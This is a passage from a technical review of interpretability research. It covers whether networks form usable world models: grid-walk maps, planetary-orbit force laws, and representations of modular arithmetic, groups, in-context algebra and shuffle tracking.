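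### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Lepori and colleagues | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | a random walk, from which the model must infer the grid | complete rules under unfamiliar names |
| Models whose activations they examined | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 | mainly QwQ-32B |
| Length of reasoning | none before the answer | about 16,000 tokens |
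| Task used to test the representation | a new puzzle about the grid | the puzzle in which the representation formed |
| Evidence that the model uses it | success on the new puzzle | a change in accuracy after steering |

The difference in the prompts may matter most. Gemma and OLMo also did much better when Lepori and colleagues stated the coordinates, so part of QwQ's advantage may come from having the rules written in its prompt. QwQ also returns repeatedly to the same actions during its long reasoning, which keeps refreshing its representations of them, whereas in adaptive world modeling the walk stops before the puzzle begins.

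The two groups also set different standards. A representation that raises accuracy by two points causally affects the answer, but a model relying on it alone would still fail nearly every puzzle. The same representation could therefore pass Kharlapenko and colleagues' test and appear inert in Lepori and colleagues'. QwQ used its representations in the task where they formed, so its results do not show that it can use them flexibly in other tasks.

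Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving an open reasoning model the grid puzzle and varying whether the prompt states the coordinates and how much the model may write before it answers. In each condition, they would swap the positions of "wing" and "jam" on the model's internal map wherever either word appears, without changing the text. If the model uses the map, it should then answer that "city" becomes "jam". As a control, they would swap the two words' values along other directions by an equal amount.

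If the exchange worked only when the prompt stated the coordinates, the main obstacle would be forming a usable map from the walk. If it worked only after long reasoning, the map would become usable only through the extra text. A failed exchange after long reasoning would be harder to interpret, because the model could read the positions from text it had already written. The researchers would therefore also need to edit the activations for that text.

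The same approach could be used with Mystery BlocksWorld. Kharlapenko and colleagues added vectors for the wrong actions but reported only how often the model solved the puzzle. If they swapped the vectors for "attack" and "succumb", a model that relied on these vectors should write "succumb" when it needs to pick up a block. Errors that matched the swap would be much stronger evidence than a two-point change in accuracy.

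## Testing what carries over to a new task: the planetary orbit experiments

The open models in Lepori and colleagues' study could continue a walk on a hidden grid but did poorly on a puzzle about the same grid. Planetary orbits allow a more precise test, because physicists know exactly what should carry over. For one planet and one star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravity give the same positions, so a network that forecasts orbits perfectly could have learned either, but only Newton's law gives the force that bends the planet's path.

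In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network and then gave it new tasks to find its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data. Many rules always fit a few examples, so a network's predictions for the remaining cases show which inputs it treats as alike.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The researchers first choose a candidate world model, which assigns every input to a state. Their simplest domain is a line of two to five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each move takes it one step right or left, or leaves it in place. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they belong to the same state.

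Next, the researchers give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the network. If the network has learned positions, sequences that end at the same position should get the same prediction in every round. Two scores measure this:

R-IB = *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) = *φ*(*x*′) )

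D-IB = 1 − *P*( *m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′), given that *φ*(*x*) ≠ *φ*(*x*′) )

Here *m*(*x*) is the network's prediction for input *x* after fine-tuning, *φ*(*x*) is the state of *x*, and *P* is the share of cases over all pairs of inputs and all rounds. R-IB measures how often the network makes the same prediction for inputs with the same state, and D-IB measures how often it makes different predictions for inputs with different states.

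Suppose a network goes only by the last move. It then treats "right" like the sequences that end at position 3, because they also end in "right". Its predictions in four rounds might be:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | "right" (position 2) | "right, right, left" (position 2) | "right, right" (position 3) | "right, stay, right" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
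| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences for position 2 agree in two of the four rounds, and the two for position 3 agree in all four, so R-IB is 6/8 = 0.75. Across different positions, 4 of the 16 comparisons disagree, so D-IB is 4/16 = 0.25.

A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of only 0.5, because two states get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues report D-IB values as high as 0.99, so they must have rescaled the scores. A table caption in their paper gives 1 as perfect, but the appendix gives 0 as perfect and 1 as random guessing. Only the caption fits the published numbers. The simplest conversion that matches it replaces R-IB with 2 × R-IB − 1 and D-IB with 2 × D-IB.

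| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes by the last move | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

On this scale, random guessing earns a perfect D-IB, so a high value means little unless R-IB is high too.

### The line and the Othello board

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five types of network, on the line and on Othello, where a state is an arrangement of discs on the board. After training on sequences of moves, every network made a legal top prediction 100% of the time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned untrained networks on the same labels. The table gives the rescaled scores for three of the five types, using a line with five positions. LSTM is an older design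 that reads a sequence one step at a time, and Mamba-2 is a newer alternative to the transformer.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
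| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The LSTM did best on the line, perhaps because it carries a running summary from step to step, which helps it keep track of a position. The trained transformer did worst. On Othello, the trained transformer was no better than the untrained one at respecting states, and worse at distinguishing them. Taken at face value, this means that training on Othello games gave the transformer no tendency to rely on the board in new tasks.

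The networks may have learned a coarser grouping, by legal moves rather than by exact board. Vafa and colleagues split D-IB by whether two different boards allow the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, and all the other networks also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the right moves. Representing more than the legal moves would have little immediate benefit for predicting the next move, which is what the network was trained to do.

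A network that does represent the board can also score poorly on the probe. Two boards that differ by a single disc should have similar activations, so after fine-tuning on only 100 examples, the network will tend to give them the same prediction. Because the random labels are independent, this lowers D-IB even if the network represents the board perfectly.

The results were different on three more natural tasks. The networks had to determine whether black or white had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black had more discs along the edges. The trained transformer was right 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for the untrained one. Training improved accuracy for every type of network on every task, so something useful carried over even where the inductive bias scores had not improved.

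Vafa and colleagues nevertheless report that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better. They combine the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report that this ratio's correlations with accuracy on the three tasks are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without giving signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives nearly the same numbers, but all negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. The main reason is one untrained network, whose D-IB of 0.99 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeds 5. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77, so it is probably the more useful of the two scores.

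### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The orbit network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that don't pull on one another. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. The training data contained 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, the mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

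Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets in which the output was a linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For each pair of inputs, they measured the difference between the network's two predictions, averaged it across the datasets, and compared it with the same measure for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

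They then tested the force of gravity directly. Newton's law gives its size as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the planets of our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle that averaged the two known cases with the most similar states did well, so the examples contained enough information.

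A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, since a heavy and a light planet follow the same path around a much heavier star. This does not affect the test, because the researchers scaled the forces for each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. In a larger test on the size of the force, they gave the network two known forces from every test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal both masses, and this network did no better.

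To find out what law the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula could include the two masses and the distance, along with addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions, each sample representing a different galaxy.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
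|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the formulas may differ only because the search found no stable pattern. If the masses are in solar units, as in the simulations, *m*₁ is at most 0.001. The second formula is then nearly constant, while the third and fourth change greatly with tiny changes in the planet's mass. The results are good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but they reveal little about what the predictions follow instead.

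A smaller test covered three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the size of the force at ten of them. They had to fill in the rest, though the numbers were not labeled as forces. Most of their predictions were poor, although symbolic regression on them found simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network. An inverse-square law makes the task easy. In the sample prompt, multiplying either of the first two known values by the squared distance gives about 0.0212, and dividing that by the squared distance at any other point gives the missing value. The models' training text surely included Newton's law, so the test mainly shows that they failed to identify where it applied.

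### Ellipses or forces

Seven months later, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network had failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The first of three problems they identified was the bins. A transformer starts with unrelated random numbers for each token, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the trained network's token embeddings that tracked the true coordinate, the best one had an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun, and a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clusters.

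Liu and colleagues argue that the network can't calculate gravity with a map this poor, because doing so requires knowing distances. But the network predicts positions almost perfectly, so it must have more precise information about location than this direction captures. Later layers may reconstruct that information in a nonlinear form.

In small experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens *D* and the number of bins *V*:

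1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. In larger experiments, adding data helped much less, but reducing the number of bins still helped a great deal.

A network can avoid this problem by taking the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that this happens because, when a network predicts many steps in a row, each small error becomes part of the next input, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network learned to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

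The remaining problem is that the network sees a long history. Over a short time Δ*t*, a planet's position **r** changes approximately as follows:

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(Δ*t*)²

The first two terms repeat the planet's last step, and the term with the acceleration **a** corrects for gravity. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, **a** = −**r**/*r*³ and Δ*t* = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one step. Repeating that step would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Its acceleration at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), so the correction is (−0.04, 0), and the formula gives (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimal places.

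A network that sees only the last two positions can do the first part by subtraction, but it must calculate the correction from the planet's distance and direction. In effect, it has to compute the force per unit of mass. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

The results from linear probes matched this reasoning. Liu and colleagues probed for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, which are its two half-widths and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun.

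| Past positions the network sees | Force (R²) | Ellipse parameters (R²) | Error in long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The ellipse-fitting network makes better long-term predictions because it combines many points, so an error in any one of them matters less. A physicist who chose the network with the more accurate forecasts would therefore get the one that represents force less precisely.

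The remedy may not work on Vafa and colleagues' original data. Liu and colleagues gave every simulated star the same mass, so a planet's position was enough to determine its acceleration. In the original data, the stars' masses varied tenfold. A network given only two positions could not infer the star's mass, so it could not calculate how strongly the planet's path should bend.

An untrained network would also be a useful comparison for the score of 0.999. The force in these simulations is a smooth function of just two coordinates, so a linear probe might recover it even from a network with random weights. Liu and colleagues also reported the best score from any layer. The reversal for the ellipse parameters is harder to explain this way, since nothing would lead a network with random weights to calculate the shape of an orbit.

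### When fine-tuning hides what a network knows

The 2026 conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* states that the correct world model is impossible to learn without helpful inductive biases. Internò and colleagues found evidence that an ordinary transformer can at least come close to learning it. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared ways of reading out the force on 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions.

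| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most and made the planet's speed and distance from the star harder to read from them. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the sun repelled the planet. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. A network can fit such data without most of what it learned about other stars.

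Part of the difference between the methods may also come from the amount of training data. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for training the linear probe, far more than the small fine-tuning dataset contained. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same examples.

The probe's success does not show that the network had learned Newton's law either. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. The correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and the size of the force was off by about 70% for Uranus. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's output, the best formula was 0.1/*r*² plus a group of sine terms. In a simpler candidate, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), gravity grows stronger with distance.

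A similar reversal has happened with the New York taxi model, whose routes had implied an incoherent street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the version trained on random walks contains a highly accurate map of Manhattan's intersections and streets, and that interventions show the model uses it to navigate. A model can still make mistakes with a good map, because it also has to track its location and connect that to its next turn.

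A network may therefore fail after fine-tuning even if it had the right representation beforehand, because the fine-tuning damaged the representation or the examples didn't lead the network to use it. Vafa and colleagues' result still matters to a physicist who hopes to adapt such a network to a new problem with a few measurements. The physicist gains little from the network's representation of distance if the adaptation destroys it or doesn't draw on it.

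### What a high probe score leaves open

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* shows that a probe can succeed even when the rules of motion are wrong. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the researchers gave a planning program the exact current positions and speeds but added errors to its predictions of what would happen next. A probe still scored an R² of 1, while the program got worse at the task as the errors grew.

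The study also found the opposite case in trained networks, where some controllers did well even though their internal predictions soon drifted away from what actually happened. One of them, TD-MPC2, has separate components that choose actions and estimate future rewards. When the researchers removed these and planned with its internal predictions alone, the versions that worked from images did much worse at swinging up a pendulum or a pole, because the removed components had been compensating for a poor model of the dynamics.

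A network that learns every transition it sees may still fail to infer others that follow from them. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers on an artificial world in which a move from A to B has an inverse that leads from B back to A. The networks learned all the transitions they had seen but got at most 0.4% of the withheld inverses right, no better than chance. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help. But the same network reached 97% when the researchers trained it to combine transitions, using the same world and paths. The architecture could therefore represent the inverses, but training on the next state alone did not lead it to do so.

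Liu and colleagues did not test whether their force-computing network could learn new tasks more easily, so its probe score of 0.999 does not show whether it could. In November 2026, Christou, Kar and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, using networks like Vafa and colleagues'. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force vectors per orbit and scored each predicted direction by the cosine of its angle from the true one, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. With the original kind of training, the average score over 16 orbits was 0.337. It was 0.544 for a network that used positions relative to the star and also learned to predict how its own activations for each body would change. That is clearly better but still poor, because pointing every force vector at the star would score 1.

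This advantage carried over to changed orbits without further fine-tuning. The scores were 0.308 and 0.508 on more elongated orbits, and 0.271 and 0.413 with stars of twice the mass. As Christou and colleagues acknowledge, the direction of the force does not depend on the masses, so the doubled-mass test does not show whether the networks have learned how mass affects the force's strength. The better network's results also come from a single training run.

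Different networks were again best at learning forces and at forecasting ordinary orbits. A network with a component that calculates the distances and relative motions of the bodies forecast ordinary orbits best, with a mean squared error of 0.06 AU². The network that learned forces best had more than twice that error. But it made the best forecasts on very elongated orbits and over much longer periods, where its error was less than a third of that of the same network without the extra training goal.

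## How networks represent mathematical structure

A network can forecast an orbit well using a force law, an ellipse or a rough approximation of either. In algebra, however, every answer is exactly right or wrong, and some tasks are small enough for researchers to trace a network's whole calculation.

### Addition on a clock face

On a clock, five hours after 9 is 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means starting again from zero at every multiple of 12. Each hour takes up 30°, so 9 lies at 270° and 5 at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, or a full turn plus 60°, and 2 lies at 60°.

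A network can do the same with coordinates. It stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle, which place the number on a circle, and combines them with two rules from trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For *A* = 270° and *B* = 150°, the first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of the point at 60°. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, while the answers 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

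Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a one-layer transformer they had trained to add modulo 113. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single clock barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from its neighbours, which score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using five clocks at once. A step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a full turn on one clock, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total, while the number after it scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97.

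The five clocks have ten coordinates in total, and Nanda and colleagues found a direction in the network's activations for each coordinate. When they removed these directions, the network did worse than random guessing. When they kept only these directions, its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) fell by half. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main processing layer with trigonometric formulas, and accuracy stayed the same. Few other representations have passed such thorough tests of whether the network uses them.

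The network learned this method surprisingly late. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorized them, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The clocks had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, but accuracy on new pairs didn't improve until much later because the memorized answers still interfered.

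*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic patterns in diffusion models trained on modular arithmetic with numbers shown as images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums.

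*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a transformer turns multiplication modulo a prime into clock addition. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Since 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth, multiplying them means adding 3 and 5 to get the eighth power, which is the same as the second power, 2. Earlier analyses found a jumble of frequencies because they looked for waves along the ordinary order of the numbers instead of the order of the powers. Researchers may not know which order to try when the mathematics is unfamiliar.

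### What networks learn about groups

Clock addition is an example of a group. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into an element of the same set. The operation must meet three conditions. The placing of brackets makes no difference, so (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*). One element, the identity, leaves every other element unchanged. And every element has an inverse that undoes it. The quarter turns of a square form a group with four elements:

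| First turn ↓, second turn → | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Here 0 is the identity, and 1 and 3 undo each other. The group is commutative, meaning the order of the two turns doesn't matter. The elements 0 and 2 form a smaller group, called a subgroup. As in every group's table, no element appears twice in any row or column.

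In many groups, the order in which elements are combined matters, as it does when shuffling objects, so angles on a circle are not enough to represent them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks represent the elements of these groups as matrices and multiply the matrices.

A network that can fill in a group's multiplication table may not represent the properties a mathematician would notice in it. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on several families of groups and looked for signs of subgroups, commutativity and the identity, none of which were explicit in the training data.

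The best evidence was for subgroups. A linear probe could often detect whether both elements of a pair belonged to a given subgroup, and it did worse on random sets of the same size. The result varied between training runs, even among networks that had learned the operation equally well. For the group formed by the 120 ways of ordering five objects, the probe found a subgroup in networks that had taken more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not in those that had learned it in 20 to 50.

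The evidence for commutativity was weaker. In a clock group with 100 elements, the activations for *xy* and *yx* were more alike than those for other pairs with the same answer. But a transformer receives the same two tokens in either order, so some of this similarity may come from its architecture.

The researchers found no sign that the networks treat the identity as special. They removed some elements from the training data entirely, and no network could reliably predict that combining one of them with the identity leaves it unchanged. This test was probably too hard. Each element had its own arbitrary input code, so a network could not learn which output an unseen code stood for. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) had reported that GPT-2 learned both commutativity and the identity, but on a group of only five elements.

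### From attention patterns to theorems

In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (November 2026), Grigsby, Lin and colleagues trained a small transformer on an infinite group, the symmetries of a floor tiled with equilateral triangles. Three reflections, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, generate the group, so every symmetry can be written as a word in these letters. Some symmetries have several shortest words. For example, *a*₁*a*₂*a*₁ and *a*₂*a*₁*a*₂ are shortest words for the same symmetry, so its shortest words can begin or end with either *a*₁ or *a*₂. The transformer had to name every letter that can begin a symmetry's shortest words or, in a separate task, every letter that can end them.

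The researchers then looked at which letters the transformer attended to. For possible endings, it attended more to every other position in the word. This led them to a rule, which they proved without the model's help. The last letter of a shortest word is always a possible ending. The second-to-last letter is also one if, counting back from the last letter in steps of two, any two consecutive letters counted are the same. No other letter can be an ending. In *a*₁*a*₂*a*₁, the first and third letters match, so *a*₂ is also a possible ending.

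For possible beginnings, attention concentrated on the start of the word. Grigsby and colleagues then proved that the first six letters always determine the answer if one writes each symmetry as the alphabetically first of its shortest words. Experts probably knew both results already, but the researchers found neither stated in the literature.

These proofs hold whether or not the attention patterns explain how the transformer works, which the researchers did not establish. They also help in interpreting its accuracy. On alphabetically first words, the transformer was almost perfect up to 36 letters, while on random words its accuracy began to fall at five letters. But only 63 alphabetically first words have six letters or fewer, and a network that memorized them could identify the possible beginnings of any longer one. In one run, the training data included all 63, and the transformer got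 every unseen word right.

### When symbols change meaning

In the studies described so far, each symbol always stood for the same element. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) instead assigned letters to elements at random for each sequence. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts such as "bk = f", using 16 letters. Each sequence drew on one or more groups with up to ten elements. The letter "f" could be the identity in one sequence and a half turn in the next, so the network could not learn a fixed meaning for it.

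Suppose a sequence contains four facts:

ff = k, bk = f, kk = m, mb = b

The next table answers four possible questions, each by a different rule.

| Question | Rule | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ff = | Copying | The sequence contains this fact | k |
| kb = | Commutative copying | The sequence contains bk = f, with the letters reversed | f |
| mf = | Identity recognition | m left b unchanged, so m is the identity | f |
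| fk = | Cancellation | ff = k rules out k, bk = f rules out f, and kk = m rules out m | b |

Cancellation works because no element appears twice in a row or column of a group's table. Since f followed by f gives k, f followed by k must give something other than k. The letters m, f, k and b stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 quarter turns, but applying the rules doesn't require knowing this.

After 200 facts, the model can answer about 90% of questions by copying, so Todd and colleagues also tested it on questions whose answer did not appear in the sequence in either order. It was still almost perfect, including on three eight-element groups it had never seen in training.

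To see which rules the model used, the researchers wrote sequences that only one rule could solve. With 50 facts, the model got 97% to 100% right for the four rules in the table, but 60% when it had to chain facts using associativity, (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*). A model can therefore do well on an unseen group even if it is unreliable at using associativity, one of the conditions that define a group.

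Quasigroups satisfy only some of those conditions. They obey cancellation but may break the bracket condition, and the model got at most 50% of the uncopyable questions about them right. When the facts and cancellation left only one possible answer, it reached 100% after about 50 facts, so the cancellation rule does carry over. Its near-zero accuracy on magmas, which need not obey any law, is less informative, because the other entries in an arbitrary table can't be used to infer the missing one, so no solver could do well.

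### Testing the rules inside the model

Todd and colleagues tested each rule by changing activations.

| Rule | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Take one attention head's output from a sequence that contains the answer and put it into one that doesn't | The answer's probability rises by 0.91 |
| Commutative copying | The same, for a fact with its letters reversed | The answer's probability rises by 0.48 |
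| Identity recognition | Push the activations towards those for identity questions and insert a false fact that makes one letter look like the identity | The model answers with the other letter 96% or 80% of the time, depending on which letter the false fact concerns |
| Cancellation | Exchange the part of the activations that holds the candidate letters between two sequences | The model gives the predicted new answer 99.8% of the time |

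A single attention head does most of the copying, whether or not the rule applies. In groups where order matters, the reversed fact often gives the wrong answer, but the head still promotes it, and other parts of the network have to correct the error.

Two heads contribute to identity recognition. One promotes both letters in the question, and the other, the copying head, suppresses the letter that earlier facts showed to be the identity. Promotion alone made the model answer with one of the two letters 99% of the time, but gave both about the same score. A false fact then determined which of the two the model chose.

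The 99.8% figure makes the cancellation result look more decisive than it is. The researchers trained a small network component to find the part of the activations that would make the exchange succeed, and it found this part in the last layer. Because that layer is close to the output, the exchange may do little more than directly raise the scores of some letters. The result shows that the model keeps a list of candidates and eliminates some, but it reveals less about how earlier layers build the list.

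### Circles or rules

When symbols have fixed meanings, a network can give each number a permanent place on a circle and add by rotation. When "f" means something new in every sequence, it has no permanent place, so the network compares facts instead. This difference may also explain why Todd and colleagues found a rule for the identity while Kvinge and colleagues did not. On a circle, adding zero is a rotation by 0°, which needs no special rule. Such a rule would also rarely apply, since the identity appears in only 199 of the 10,000 products in a group of 100 elements. When the letters change meaning, recognizing the identity alone solves 29% of the questions that copying can't.

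The studies behind this contrast used different tasks and networks, so the change in meaning may not be the only cause. New meanings also don't rule out geometric representations, since Llama formed a map of the hidden word grid, even if that map was partly a by-product of copying. When a prompt introduces an unfamiliar kind of mathematics, researchers should look for both a map of its elements and rules that apply whatever the symbols mean.

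### Keeping track of shuffles

In the experiments above, the network combines two elements at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow a series of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and report the order after each. MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) compares the task to following an object under one of several identical cups.

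The models combined neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for eight shuffles and seven for 100. A transformer that updated the arrangement after every shuffle, with one update per layer, would need about 100 layers for 100 shuffles. The bracket condition makes pairing possible because it lets a solver combine the last two shuffles before working out the result of the earlier ones.

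Some models also used a shortcut to narrow down the possible orders. Any shuffle is a series of swaps, and the total number of swaps is either even or odd. In early layers, the models could work out whether the total was even or odd by counting the odd shuffles, and this ruled out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. They then found the exact order by combining shuffles in pairs. Models that used this shortcut tended to fail on shorter sequences than models that did not.

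To identify the two methods, Li and colleagues measured how far into a sequence probes could read the arrangement at each layer. They also copied activations into an altered run to see which ones restored the right answer. They caution that each method would produce its own pattern of results, but finding that pattern doesn't prove that a model uses the method. Model size had little effect on which method a model learned, but the order of the training data alone could determine it.

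The even shuffles form the subgroup that Kvinge and colleagues could find in only some of their networks. Li and colleagues could detect whether the result was even or odd in the early layers of models that used the shortcut, but in the other models, they could detect this only at the last layer or not at all. A failed probe for a subgroup may therefore mean that the network solves the task in another way. These models also complicate the idea of a world model as a record of states, because their middle layers hold the combined effect of several shuffles, which a probe for the current arrangement would miss.

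### Numbers in language models

Large language models also represent numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a spiral-like structure in how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers. Position along one direction depends on a number's size, while positions on four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, respectively. On the circle for 10, for instance, 23 and 33 share a position because they have the same last digit.

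The spiral represents each number with only nine values. When the researchers replaced the activations for the first number in a sum with values calculated from the spiral, the replacement had 86% of the effect of copying the real activations. Using the nine strongest directions in the activations instead had 73% of the effect. But those nine directions did better than the spiral for multiplying by 1.5, dividing without a remainder and solving a simple equation, so models probably use some other structure for these tasks.

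The circles also work somewhat differently than in the small network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B has to name the month six months after August, it first adds in base 10, here 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It handles hours and days of the week in a similar way. Llama has learned ordinary addition from a vast amount of text, and it reuses that skill instead of building a new clock for each cycle, such as one with 12 positions for months. The same may happen with new mathematics if it resembles something the model has already learned.

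In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs* (2025), Kvinge, Coda and colleagues examined how language models represent operations such as addition and multiplication. The models stored a lot of information, such as which numbers divide the two being multiplied, and sometimes reproduced part of a geometric structure such as the plane. But these representations tended to hold only locally and were not robust.

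### Advanced mathematics

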